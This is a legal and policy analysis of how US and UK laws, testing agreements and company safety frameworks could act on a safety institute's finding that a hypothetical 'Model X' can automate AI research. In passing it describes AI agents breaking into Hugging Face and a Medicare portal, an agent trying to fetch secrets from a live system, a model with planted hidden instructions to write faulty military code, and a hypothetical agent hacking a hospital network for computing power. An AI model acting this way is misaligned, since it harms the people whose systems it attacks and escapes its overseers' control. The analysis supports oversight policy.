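A finding that Model X can automate AI research would be weak evidence under either law, because being able to run experiments does not show that anyone might tamper with a military system. A finding that the developer had planted hidden instructions in Model X to write faulty code for military users would be far more relevant. Under section 3252, the under secretary for intelligence could use CAISI's tests but would still have to make a separate assessment.

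The D.C. Circuit's reading could also hurt a cautious developer. If CAISI reported that Model X had learned in training to refuse certain military tasks, the department could cite the report as evidence of manipulation. But the department could exclude Model X only from government work, and Friday's public release would still be lawful.

Hegseth had tried to go further, announcing on X on 27 February that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The government later conceded that no statute allowed this. But several law firms had already sent their clients alerts suggesting that military contractors might want to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic, so the announcement may still have cost the company business.

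### The Defense Production Act

Three days before that announcement, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and warned that the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and make it supply Claude without its restrictions. Lin pointed out that a company cannot easily be both essential to national security and a threat to it. Hegseth did not invoke the Act.

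The Act lets the president require companies to put defence contracts ahead of other work, and to accept defence contracts they are able to perform. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. It is uncertain whether these powers include forcing a company to retrain a model or remove its safeguards, because the company can argue that the government is demanding a new product rather than priority for an existing one.

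CAISI's finding could help officials show that Model X was valuable for defence. The likely result would be an order to supply the government first, which would not stop the developer from also releasing the model to the public.

Using the Act to keep Model X off the market would be harder. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption to civilian supply. A developer can copy a model at almost no cost, so Model X itself is hardly scarce. The computing power needed to run it might be scarce, and a president could more plausibly reserve some of that for defence work.

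### Federal purchasing

Agencies need no special power to stop buying a product, and Lin accepted that the Department of War was free to choose its AI supplier. But agencies may not use that freedom to punish a company for its opinions. In February, Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Treasury, the State Department and others began doing so, some within hours. Lin ruled that the directive was unlawful retaliation and that agencies had acted without first giving Anthropic notice or a chance to respond.

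A CAISI finding could make a similar decision easier to defend. If tests showed that Model X behaved unpredictably on long research tasks, an agency could give a technical reason for dropping it that had nothing to do with the developer's politics. But the finding would have to support the decision. Proof that Model X is very good at research would not by itself justify a laboratory's decision to stop using it, unless the agency explained what risk that ability created.

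An agency can also debar a company, which shuts it out of new contracts across the government, usually for up to three years. The test is whether the company is a responsible contractor, and typical grounds are fraud or serious breaches of earlier contracts. Building a highly capable model is neither, so the finding alone would not support debarment. If the developer had lied to an agency about what Model X could do, CAISI's results might help prove it. An official would still have to give the developer notice and a chance to respond before debarring it.

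### If the developer were foreign

The government has a stronger power over technology from countries it treats as foreign adversaries, such as China. Under Executive Order 13873 of 2019, the Commerce secretary can prohibit transactions involving information technology from those countries when the transactions pose an undue or unacceptable risk. Commerce used this power in 2024 to ban US sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

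If a Chinese company had built Model X, a CAISI finding could be important evidence, since Lutnick has tasked the center with evaluating foreign AI systems. The secretary would still have to decide that the risk was unacceptable, and the company would normally have 30 days to respond to an initial decision. Friday's release could therefore go ahead, but Commerce could later ban the model for American users as well, which an export order cannot do.

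## Which UK authorities could act on a finding

UK ministers and regulators hold powers that are narrower and less flexible than the is-informed letter that took Anthropic's models offline. Each covers one activity, such as buying a company or exporting technology. An AISI finding could be evidence for using one of these powers, but the minister or regulator would still have to show that the facts met the power's legal test. They must also use the power for the purpose Parliament intended, as the House of Lords held in *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968). A minister could not, for instance, use a takeover review as a pretext for keeping Model X off the market.

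### Takeovers and exports

Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a minister can review a deal that gives someone control of a company or an asset if they reasonably suspect that it may create a national security risk, and can freeze the deal during the review. To block or unwind the deal, the minister must conclude that the risk probably exists and reasonably consider the order necessary and proportionate. Cabinet Office ministers took over these decisions in 2023, so AISI's new department probably holds this power too.

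The Act covers software, designs and know-how as well as shares. In July 2022 the government used it to stop the University of Manchester licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. The Act also covers foreign companies that supply customers in the UK. If a fund linked to a hostile state tried to buy 30% of Model X's developer, AISI's finding would be strong evidence of what the fund stood to gain.

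The power does not apply when nobody is acquiring anything, such as when a developer trains a model and puts it on sale. Business customers gain a right to use the model, which might count as control of an asset, but the minister would have to show that a particular customer's access created the risk.

The Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers require licences for sending goods and technology out of the UK. They can add an item to the controlled list if its export could cause one of the harms named in the Act, such as damage to the UK's security. In 2024 they added quantum computers and some advanced chip technology. Licensing officials can also tell an exporter that it needs a licence for an unlisted item, because the item may help make weapons of mass destruction or may have a military use in a country under an arms embargo. Such a notice resembles an is-informed letter, but it would be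 a poor basis for an order covering every foreign customer.

AISI's results on Model X could persuade ministers to add models with similar abilities to the export control list. This would matter most for a company like London-based Google DeepMind, because copying a controlled model's weights to its American parent's computers would be an export, although selling access to customers in Britain would not. The UK has no general equivalent of the American "deemed export" rule, which treats sharing controlled technology with foreigners inside the country as an export.

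### Online content and personal data

Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires social media platforms, search engines and similar services to reduce the risk that users will come across illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and can ask a court to make internet providers block a service.

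Chatbots fit this scheme badly, because Parliament wrote it mainly for content that people share with each other or find through a search. *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026) reports that Ofcom admitted it could not deal with sexualised deepfakes made by Elon Musk's chatbot Grok. In March 2026 the government proposed, in the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act 2026, a power for ministers to rewrite the Online Safety Act by regulations to tackle illegal AI-generated content. Both Houses have to approve the regulations but cannot amend them.

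The Home Office minister Lord Hanson defended the breadth of the power by arguing that no stable technological line separates one kind of chatbot from another. Baroness Kidron, a peer who campaigns for online safety, replied that it "creates powers, but offers no promise of protection", as quoted by de Wolfe in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*. The law professor Lorna Woods told Yan that the new rules have to concern illegal activity to fit into a crime bill, but chatbots cause other problems too.

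The usefulness of an AISI finding would depend on that limit. Giving instruction in making biological weapons is already an offence under the Terrorism Act 2000, so a result like the red team's anthrax test could support new regulations, or an Ofcom investigation once regulations covered the chatbot. A finding that Model X can run experiments would support neither, because AI research is legal.

The Information Commissioner enforces data protection law and can order a company to stop using personal data unlawfully, or fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the commissioner with an Information Commission. In October 2023, for example, the commissioner issued a preliminary notice to Snap, the company behind Snapchat, for failing to properly assess the privacy risks of its My AI chatbot. A final notice could have forced Snap to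 withdraw My AI in the UK until it had properly assessed those risks. Snap produced a new assessment, and the commissioner closed the case in 2024.

AISI could supply grounds for an order like this if it found that Model X revealed private details from its training data. The commissioner would still have to find a breach of data protection law, and a model's skill at AI research is not a breach.

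### Government contracts and emergencies

Under the Procurement Act 2023, public bodies can exclude a supplier that threatens the UK's national security. Government departments decide this for themselves, while councils and most other public bodies need a minister's agreement. A minister can also put a supplier on a published debarment list after an investigation, and the supplier can appeal to a court.

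The test for exclusion concerns the supplier, so proof of Model X's abilities would be weak grounds for excluding the supplier, as it would be under the American supply-chain laws. Exclusion also affects only public contracts.

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 comes closest to a general power to stop a dangerous model. It applies to an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK, and to war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes disruption to supplies of energy, water, food or money. The King, on ministers' advice, can make emergency regulations if the emergency has begun or is about to begin, the need is urgent, and existing law might be too slow or too weak.

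These regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including banning an activity or confiscating property. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval they lapse after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones. No government used the power in the Act's first twenty years, even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

If Model X's agents were attacking British power stations, AISI's tests could help ministers show what the agents were likely to do next and why ordinary law would be too slow. Without an attack, ministers would have trouble meeting the "about to begin" condition with the finding that Model X can do week-long research projects. AISI's directors wrote in November that they were "highly uncertain" whether AI would outrun human control, and ministers would need a firmer prediction to establish an emergency.

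### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

In early December 2026, Parliament was still considering the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would give ministers a further power. The bill would update the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which set security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health. It would extend the rules to large data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and suppliers that a regulator designates as critical. They would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. According to *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, companies providing these services in the UK would be covered wherever they are established.

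Ministers could give directions to a regulated organisation if they considered them necessary for national security and proportionate. In the Bill as introduced, the maximum penalty for ignoring a direction was the higher of £17 million and 10% of worldwide turnover. A minister who had read AISI's results could tell a power company to disconnect Model X from its control systems, and the company would have to obey. The minister could not tell the developer to withdraw Model X unless the developer was itself a regulated organisation.

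Ministers might keep some directions partly secret, which worried the opposition. In February, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether some part of Parliament could examine even the redacted ones. The minister answered "Yes", but Spencer raised the matter again two weeks later after receiving a letter about it (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate*, 2026).

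It is unclear whether an AI developer would be a regulated organisation under the Bill. Baroness Kidron and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to its list of digital services, to find out whether ministers thought the list already included generative AI. A developer might also be regulated as a critical supplier if an essential service depended on its model so heavily that a failure could seriously disrupt the economy or daily life.

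The government at first resisted any special treatment of AI. In February, a minister rejected AI-specific incident reporting because the Bill was "technology-agnostic", according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*, a record of the committee debate. In May, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, supported by 11 MPs, proposed a "kill switch" that would have let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and run regular exercises, and they would have been given as much notice as possible so that they could go to the High Court.

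The Bill left the Commons on 16 June and went through committee stage in the Lords on 1 and 3 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and peers wanted the Bill to do more about AI. Lord Clement-Jones proposed a version of the kill switch. Lord Tarassenko sought three amendments linked to statutory powers for AISI, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Others wanted a single regulator. The Cabinet Office rejected the kill switch, telling the BBC that the UK cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere, Mondaq (2026) reported.

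That answer is right about models run abroad but weaker about those run in Britain, because a switch could still have stopped a model in a British data centre. A direction under the Bill would also have most effect there.

The government had its own plans to widen the Bill. According to Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, the government's 64 amendments included a regime for high-risk vendors and a scheme that could force companies to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing. An adverse AISI report might influence such a review. However, like the procurement rules, the scheme would control who supplies a customer, not what a developer may release.

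### The October package

On 12 October, Narayan announced a set of measures on AI security in a speech at Imperial College London. Some of them improved the government's own defences. The government extended the work of two pilot projects that had used advanced AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 departments, according to the accompanying statement by Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. It would also work with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre on plans for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. On new law, Narayan said only that ministers were "considering" how the Bill could deal with loss of control, for instance through the reporting of near misses.

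Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the lack of any new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. She also told ITPro that the reporting proposal might apply only to the "victims" of an incident, meaning the operators of essential services, and not to AI companies. Neal Swaelens, head of the security company Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that a reporting duty has little effect if nobody notices the incident. He gave the example of an OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal that took months to come to light.

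The government answered that these were "just the first steps". Ministers wanted to discuss proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out. A week later, on 19 October, they tabled an AI amendment to the Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with consultation and further regulations to follow. The amendment met part of Polo's criticism by proposing a new power, but what developers would have to do, and when, would depend on regulations that ministers had not yet written.

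Commentators disagree about how much the new clause would do. In an UnHerd opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argued that it would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make them run their own tests, with sanctions for refusal. She wrote that the developer of a model used by an energy company could fall within the Bill as a critical supplier. She objected that Parliament would have little time to examine the power, and that Britain relies on American and Chinese models that their developers might withhold. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US.

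Jack Miller, whose company HelmGuard uses AI agents, read the clause much more narrowly in *Cyber security*, an opinion article for LBC. He wrote that it lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. One of HelmGuard's agents had tried to fetch secrets from a live system, but the company's defences stopped it. Because no incident followed, HelmGuard would not have had to report the attempt. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked which incidents the clause would cover, the minister had no example ready and suggested that he might reply by letter.

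The two readings are partly compatible, because a narrow trigger can still lead to wide powers once it applies. Miller was writing after MPs had debated the clause, and his account fits the government's stated purpose better. On his reading, a finding that Model X can automate AI research would not trigger the powers. But if Model X's agents broke out of a test and damaged a British water company's systems, the government could demand information, and AISI would be an obvious choice to help interpret it.

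The Bill had not become law by the start of December. On 30 November the government still planned to pass it, with an amendment requiring a review of whether the rules should cover government services, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had drawn more attention to this gap in coverage.

### Model X on sale in Britain

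Suppose AISI announces on Monday that Model X can carry out week-long AI research projects. The model's American developer runs it on computers in the US and plans to sell access in Britain that Friday. Each law has a different gap when applied to this finding.

| Law | What someone would still have to show | Position on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | A deal that gives someone control and creates a security risk | The developer can release Model X |
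| Export Control Act 2002 | An export from the UK | The developer can release it |
| Online Safety Act 2023 | Illegal content, on a service that the Act covers | The developer can release it, but Ofcom might investigate later |
| Data protection law | Unlawful use of personal data | The developer can release it, unless the commissioner has already ordered otherwise |
| Procurement Act 2023 | A supplier that threatens national security | The developer can release it but might lose public contracts |
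| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | An urgent emergency that has begun or is about to | The developer can release it unless emergency regulations forbid it |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, if passed | A national security reason to direct a regulated organisation | The developer can release it, but a minister could stop a power company using it |

Ministers would have a credible case for emergency regulations if AISI found that Model X could take down an electricity network and intelligence showed that a hostile group was about to use it to do so. Ministers could then order British internet providers to block the service and British data centres to stop hosting it. The developer's American computers would keep running, and people in Britain could still try to reach them through a VPN.

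### Model X in training abroad

Suppose Model X is unfinished and the developer is using it inside its American laboratory to help design a successor. AISI would know about this only if the developer told it or gave it early access. Ofcom would have no service to regulate, and British public bodies would have no contract to refuse. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would help only if the developer already supplied essential services in the UK and ministers could use the new clause to ask it for information.

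UK authorities would still have some powers over the company, though not over the training run. If the developer already sold older models in Britain, a minister could review the sale of a large stake in the company. The Information Commissioner might investigate its use of British people's data for training. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal held that UK data protection law could apply to Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, because its service helped clients monitor people's behaviour. Collecting text to train a model is less like monitoring, so the developer would have a stronger argument than Clearview that the law does not apply.

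Export controls could matter if the training depended on British technology. Ministers could use the Export Control Act 2002 to require a licence before a British company sent the developer chip designs, for example, but they would then have to justify refusing the licence. Even then, the developer might be able to finish training with the technology it already had.

Emergency regulations extend only to the UK. Ministers could give AISI's results to the US government, which could decide whether to use its own powers. Even an export order like the one against Anthropic would restrict who could access Model X, but the developer's American staff could continue training its successor.

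## Effect by agreement: testing contracts and companies' own safety rules

A developer could give an institute's finding legal force by promising to act on it. Developers have signed testing agreements with both governments and have published safety rules. None of the agreements or rules made public so far requires a developer to accept a finding about Model X. However, since January 2026 California has been able to fine large developers that break their published rules, so a promise made in those rules might be enforceable there.

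### The American testing agreements

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. The institute would receive major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It planned to work with its British counterpart and give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as "non-legally binding".

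CAISI has since renegotiated both earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described these as deepening the government's oversight, but they let officials see models earlier and gave them no say over their release. CAISI's only statement about what developers must do with the results was that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements". *US to evaluate upcoming models*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that the government disclosed neither the agreements' details nor any controls that would follow from the tests.

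Companies have acted on results anyway. NIST reported that OpenAI and Anthropic made security improvements after joint evaluations by CAISI and AISI. Developers have their own reasons to fix security faults like these.

### Cooperative research agreements

CAISI could use a firmer kind of agreement. Under 15 U.S.C. 3710a, the director of a federal laboratory can sign a cooperative research and development agreement with a company. The laboratory contributes staff, equipment or services, but no money, to a specified research project, and the company contributes its own resources. NIST used such agreements for the consortium of companies and universities it set up around the institute in 2024. It is unclear whether the May 2026 agreements take this form.

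Courts have treated cooperative research agreements as contracts. In *Spectrum Sciences* (2008), a company sued the US Air Force under one, and the Court of Federal Claims held that the Air Force had broken the agreement by misusing the company's confidential information. The statute governing these agreements, section 3710a of the U.S. Code, forbids disclosure of a partner's trade secrets and confidential business information. It also lets the laboratory protect commercially sensitive results of the joint research for up to five years, including from freedom of information requests.

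Model X would probably be obsolete before that protection ended. Section 3710a gives a laboratory no power to make its partner act on a result. It also leaves other agencies' powers intact, so the Commerce Department could still send the developer an is-informed letter.

A delay to Model X's release would be an unusual term in such an agreement, because the agreement has to concern research and development. The developer might still accept it as a condition of testing, and CAISI could then sue if the developer released the model early. Neither CAISI nor any developer has announced a term like this.

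### The British memoranda

The British government has published three memoranda with developers. The most specific, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), promises AISI "priority technical access" to the company's most advanced models. Google DeepMind also agreed to exchange information on signs that AI progress is accelerating, which would be useful evidence about a model like Model X. The memorandum lasts 36 months, until about December 2028.

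The other two companies made looser commitments. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), Anthropic agreed to continue its research with AISI and work with the government on reducing risks. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agreed only that they "may" expand OpenAI's existing partnership with AISI, for example by sharing more technical information.

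All three memoranda are "voluntary, not legally binding", and none requires the developer to change or delay a model because of AISI's results. English courts respect such wording. In *Rose and Frank Co v Crompton* (1925), an American distributor and a British paper manufacturer had written that their arrangement was not a legal agreement. The House of Lords refused to enforce the arrangement, but it did enforce the individual orders that the manufacturer had accepted.

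The memoranda also leave room for separate binding agreements. AISI may well have signed contracts with the developers on confidentiality or computer access, but no published contract restricts a model's release.

AISI's minister could sign a binding testing agreement without a new Act of Parliament, since ministers can make contracts much as private people can. Suppose the developer of Model X contracted not to release any model that AISI had found able to automate AI research. If AISI announced that finding about Model X on Monday, releasing the model on Friday would breach the contract. The House of Lords indicated in *Doherty v Allman* (1878) that courts should normally grant an injunction when someone is about to break a promise not to do a particular thing. The government might therefore be able to stop the release, although the contract would need to give English courts jurisdiction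 over an American developer.

### How AISI lost access in September 2026

AISI lost early access to some American models in September 2026 without any developer having to break a contract. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 after giving US testers access but not AISI. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told the chair of the Commons business committee that no organisation outside the US had received the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The loss was only partial at that point, because AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that only Washington would review the most advanced models in future.

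Later that month, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. ITPro, citing Politico, reported that the request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, US officials must have reviewed Astra before AISI tested it. The press reports mention no legal order behind the request.

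The administration had reversed its position by 12 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), a Reuters story. Narayan announced that day that AISI was testing the latest models, but he did not name them all. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

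Outsiders may not notice when a developer stops cooperating. According to Parallel Parliament, in January 2026 Narayan declined to say which other companies had given AISI early access to their newest models, because the government does not give a "running commentary" on testing.

### Who decides under the companies' safety rules

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a document that sets capability thresholds and the precautions that should follow. All three cover AI research automation but measure it differently. The wording in the table comes from OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's of September 2025 and Anthropic's policy as rewritten in February 2026. The companies revise these documents often.

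| Developer | Threshold for AI research | Who decides | Would week-long unaided projects cross it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High": like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical": fully automated AI research | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Probably "High", but not "Critical" on this evidence alone |
| Google DeepMind | The model could automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost | Internal governance councils | Unclear, because the finding covers neither cost nor every kind of team |
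| Anthropic | AI compresses two years of progress into one | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Unclear, because the threshold concerns the overall pace of progress |

Even a correct AISI finding might therefore not settle whether Model X had crossed its developer's own threshold. METR found that the pace of Anthropic's benchmark progress had doubled, which sounds very close to the company's threshold. But METR attributed only part of the speed-up to AI, and benchmark scores are a rough measure of progress. Anthropic still decides whether the evidence is enough to show that it has crossed the threshold.

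The frameworks do give outsiders a role. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can ask independent experts for their opinion, which it then considers as part of its evidence. Anthropic has promised outside review of some of its risk reports. Google DeepMind aims to inform governments if a model reaches one of the company's thresholds and poses a serious, unmitigated risk to the public. An AISI or CAISI finding could count as evidence in any of these processes, but no framework makes a government's conclusion decisive.

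A company has good reasons to keep the decision. Its staff know how they trained the model and can see how their colleagues use it, whereas AISI might have only a few weeks of access. But the company also has a financial interest in the outcome, because it can lose customers if a threshold delays a release. When Anthropic rewrote its safety rules in February 2026, it removed its earlier promise to pause development if safeguards fell short.

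### Making a finding binding under California law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that does not follow its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

This lets a company bind itself to an institute's findings. Suppose the developer of Model X wrote in its framework: "If AISI or CAISI finds that a model can automate AI research, we will not release it until we have applied our strongest safeguards." If AISI made that finding about Model X and the developer then released the model without those safeguards, the developer would have broken its framework and therefore, arguably, California law, which would make the finding binding in the strict sense.

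The argument depends on the developer being large enough, meaning that it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and its group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The leading American developers easily qualify. The argument also depends on developers being free to adopt someone else's judgement. SB 53 allows this, and it calls for a framework to describe how the company uses outside assessors.

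It is less clear whether the promise concerns a risk that SB 53 covers. SB 53 frameworks address "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. AI research is not on this list, so the developer could argue that a promise about automating it falls outside the framework that SB 53 enforces, even if the promise appears in the same document. The promise would be easier to enforce if the developer explained that it adopted the threshold because a model able to improve AI systems might escape control.

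The promise would also have to be precise. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had intended those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. A promise to "take AISI's findings into account" would be even easier to avoid, since a developer could read the report and release Model X anyway.

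SB 53 also allows the developer to change its framework, but it must publish a materially changed version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore delete the promise on Thursday, release Model X on Friday, and publish the change later. California's attorney general might argue that a company must follow its published framework until it publishes a new one. That reading seems reasonable, but SB 53 does not clearly settle the point.

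A company that wanted to bind itself firmly could close these gaps with further promises.

| How the developer could avoid the finding | Promise that would prevent it |
|---|---|
| Never submit Model X for testing | Give AISI or CAISI access at least 60 days before release |
| Rely on the institute's finding staying secret | Treat a private notice from the institute as a finding |
| Argue that Model X has not reached the company's own threshold | Accept the institute's conclusion for this purpose |
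| Delete the promise on Thursday | Make changes only after 90 days' public notice |

The access promise matters most, because Anthropic could leave AISI out of its Mythos 5.1 testing without breaking any public commitment. The promise might also conflict with a White House request like the one in September, and the developer would then have to choose between following its framework and complying with the request. A request has no legal force, so the developer could not easily use it as a defence.

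Enforcement is the weakest part. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, so neither AISI nor a customer could use it to enforce the promise. The maximum penalty is small for a company that earns billions of dollars a year, and SB 53 does not expressly let a court stop a release, so a developer could treat the fine as a cost of launching Model X on time. It might worry more about an official lawsuit over a broken safety promise, particularly if it had used that promise to win customers.

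SB 53 could also lose its force if a court struck it down or Congress overrode it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order itself cannot repeal them. Transformer reported in July that a broad federal AI bill had almost no chance in this Congress because most Democrats objected to overriding state laws.

No major developer is known to have made such a promise. One reason is that a company's rivals could still release similar models. The company would also be trusting a foreign government, or an office that the White House can reshape, with the timing of its products. A joint promise by several companies would reduce the competitive disadvantage, but competitors that agree to delay products could face antitrust questions.

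### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to SB 53. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A promise in a framework to accept AISI's findings could therefore be enforceable in New York as well as California, with similar weaknesses. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it would not cover a release in December 2026.

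The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have given findings more influence. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An AISI finding could have helped the attorney general prove that Model X posed such a risk, even if the developer had promised nothing. The final version dropped that ban, so the attorney general will need to show that a developer broke a specific duty, such as the duty to follow its own framework.

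### The White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker than either state law. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump and agreed to have internal controls on their AI work, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee it. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

No statute gives the accord legal force or sets a penalty for ignoring it. It is probably not a contract either, because a contract with the US government normally requires an official with authority to make it, an intention to be legally bound and something of value from each side. In its November story on ABC News, the Associated Press reported that Trump had asked for "tremendous self-policing" and that his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. A signatory could fire its auditor or ignore the auditor's advice without breaking the law, unless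 some other rule applied.

An external auditor might read CAISI's report on Model X and advise the board to delay the release, but the board could refuse. California could enforce part of the accord if a company copied its commitments under the accord into the framework it publishes under SB 53. Companies could do this when they adopt internal standards, which are due by 31 January 2027, but the accord does not require them to copy the commitments.

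## Findings as evidence in court

A developer that lawfully releases Model X on Friday may later have to defend that decision in court. Suppose that a year after the launch, a customer leaves Model X working alone on a week-long AI research project. The model's agents look for more computing power, break into a hospital's network and shut down its systems. The hospital sues the developer, and its lawyers offer the institute's announcement about Model X as evidence. The judge would have to decide whether to admit it and how much weight to give it.

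### The American rule on official reports

American courts normally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. The main objection is that the other side cannot question the person who made it. A CAISI report would be hearsay if the hospital used it to prove what Model X can do.

Federal Rule of Evidence 803(8) makes an exception for public records. In a civil case it covers a public office's "factual findings from a legally authorized investigation", unless the opponent shows that the record is untrustworthy, according to Crushendo's study guide *Federal Rules of Evidence*. The hospital would therefore not have to prove that CAISI was right before the jury could read the report. State courts have their own rules, many of them similar.

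In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), the Supreme Court decided how far the exception goes. After a Navy training aircraft crashed and killed both pilots, their spouses sued the manufacturer, blaming a loss of engine power. The manufacturer blamed pilot error and relied on the report of a Navy investigator who agreed. An appeals court ruled that the exception covered the investigator's facts but not his conclusions.

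The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that a conclusion is admissible if it rests on a factual investigation and the judge considers it trustworthy. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the court doubted that anyone could separate facts from opinions consistently. For example, the trial judge had accepted as fact the investigator's statement that the engine was running at reduced power on impact, but the investigator had presumably inferred this from the wreckage.

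A CAISI finding would likewise mix test results with inferences from them. "Model X completed 14 of 20 projects" is a test result, and "Model X can do a skilled researcher's work for a week" is an inference from it. Under *Beech*, a jury could see both. The claim that Model X "has crossed a threshold" would be easier to exclude if nobody had defined the threshold, because no factual investigation could show that the model had crossed it.

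CAISI's tests would probably count as legally authorised, even though no statute created the center. The Navy investigator's authority came from the Navy's own legal manual, and Congress has allowed NIST to examine how AI systems fail. Courts have also applied the exception to some foreign governments' records, so an AISI report might qualify.

The developer's best argument would be about trustworthiness. The committee that drafted the rule suggested that judges consider how promptly the investigators worked, how skilled they were, whether they held a hearing and whether they had a reason to favour one side. CAISI's testers are skilled, but they hold no hearings, and either side could argue that the White House had influenced the result. The judge can exclude all or part of a report, and the opponent can still call experts to contradict anything the judge admits.

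In *Beech*, the manufacturer used the official report against the dead pilots' families. A CAISI report that Model X was below a threshold could help its developer in the same way. But the developer could not safely quote only the reassuring parts. The Supreme Court also held that the trial judge was wrong to let the manufacturer's lawyers ask one pilot's husband about two statements in his long letter on the crash, and then stop his own lawyer from bringing out the rest.

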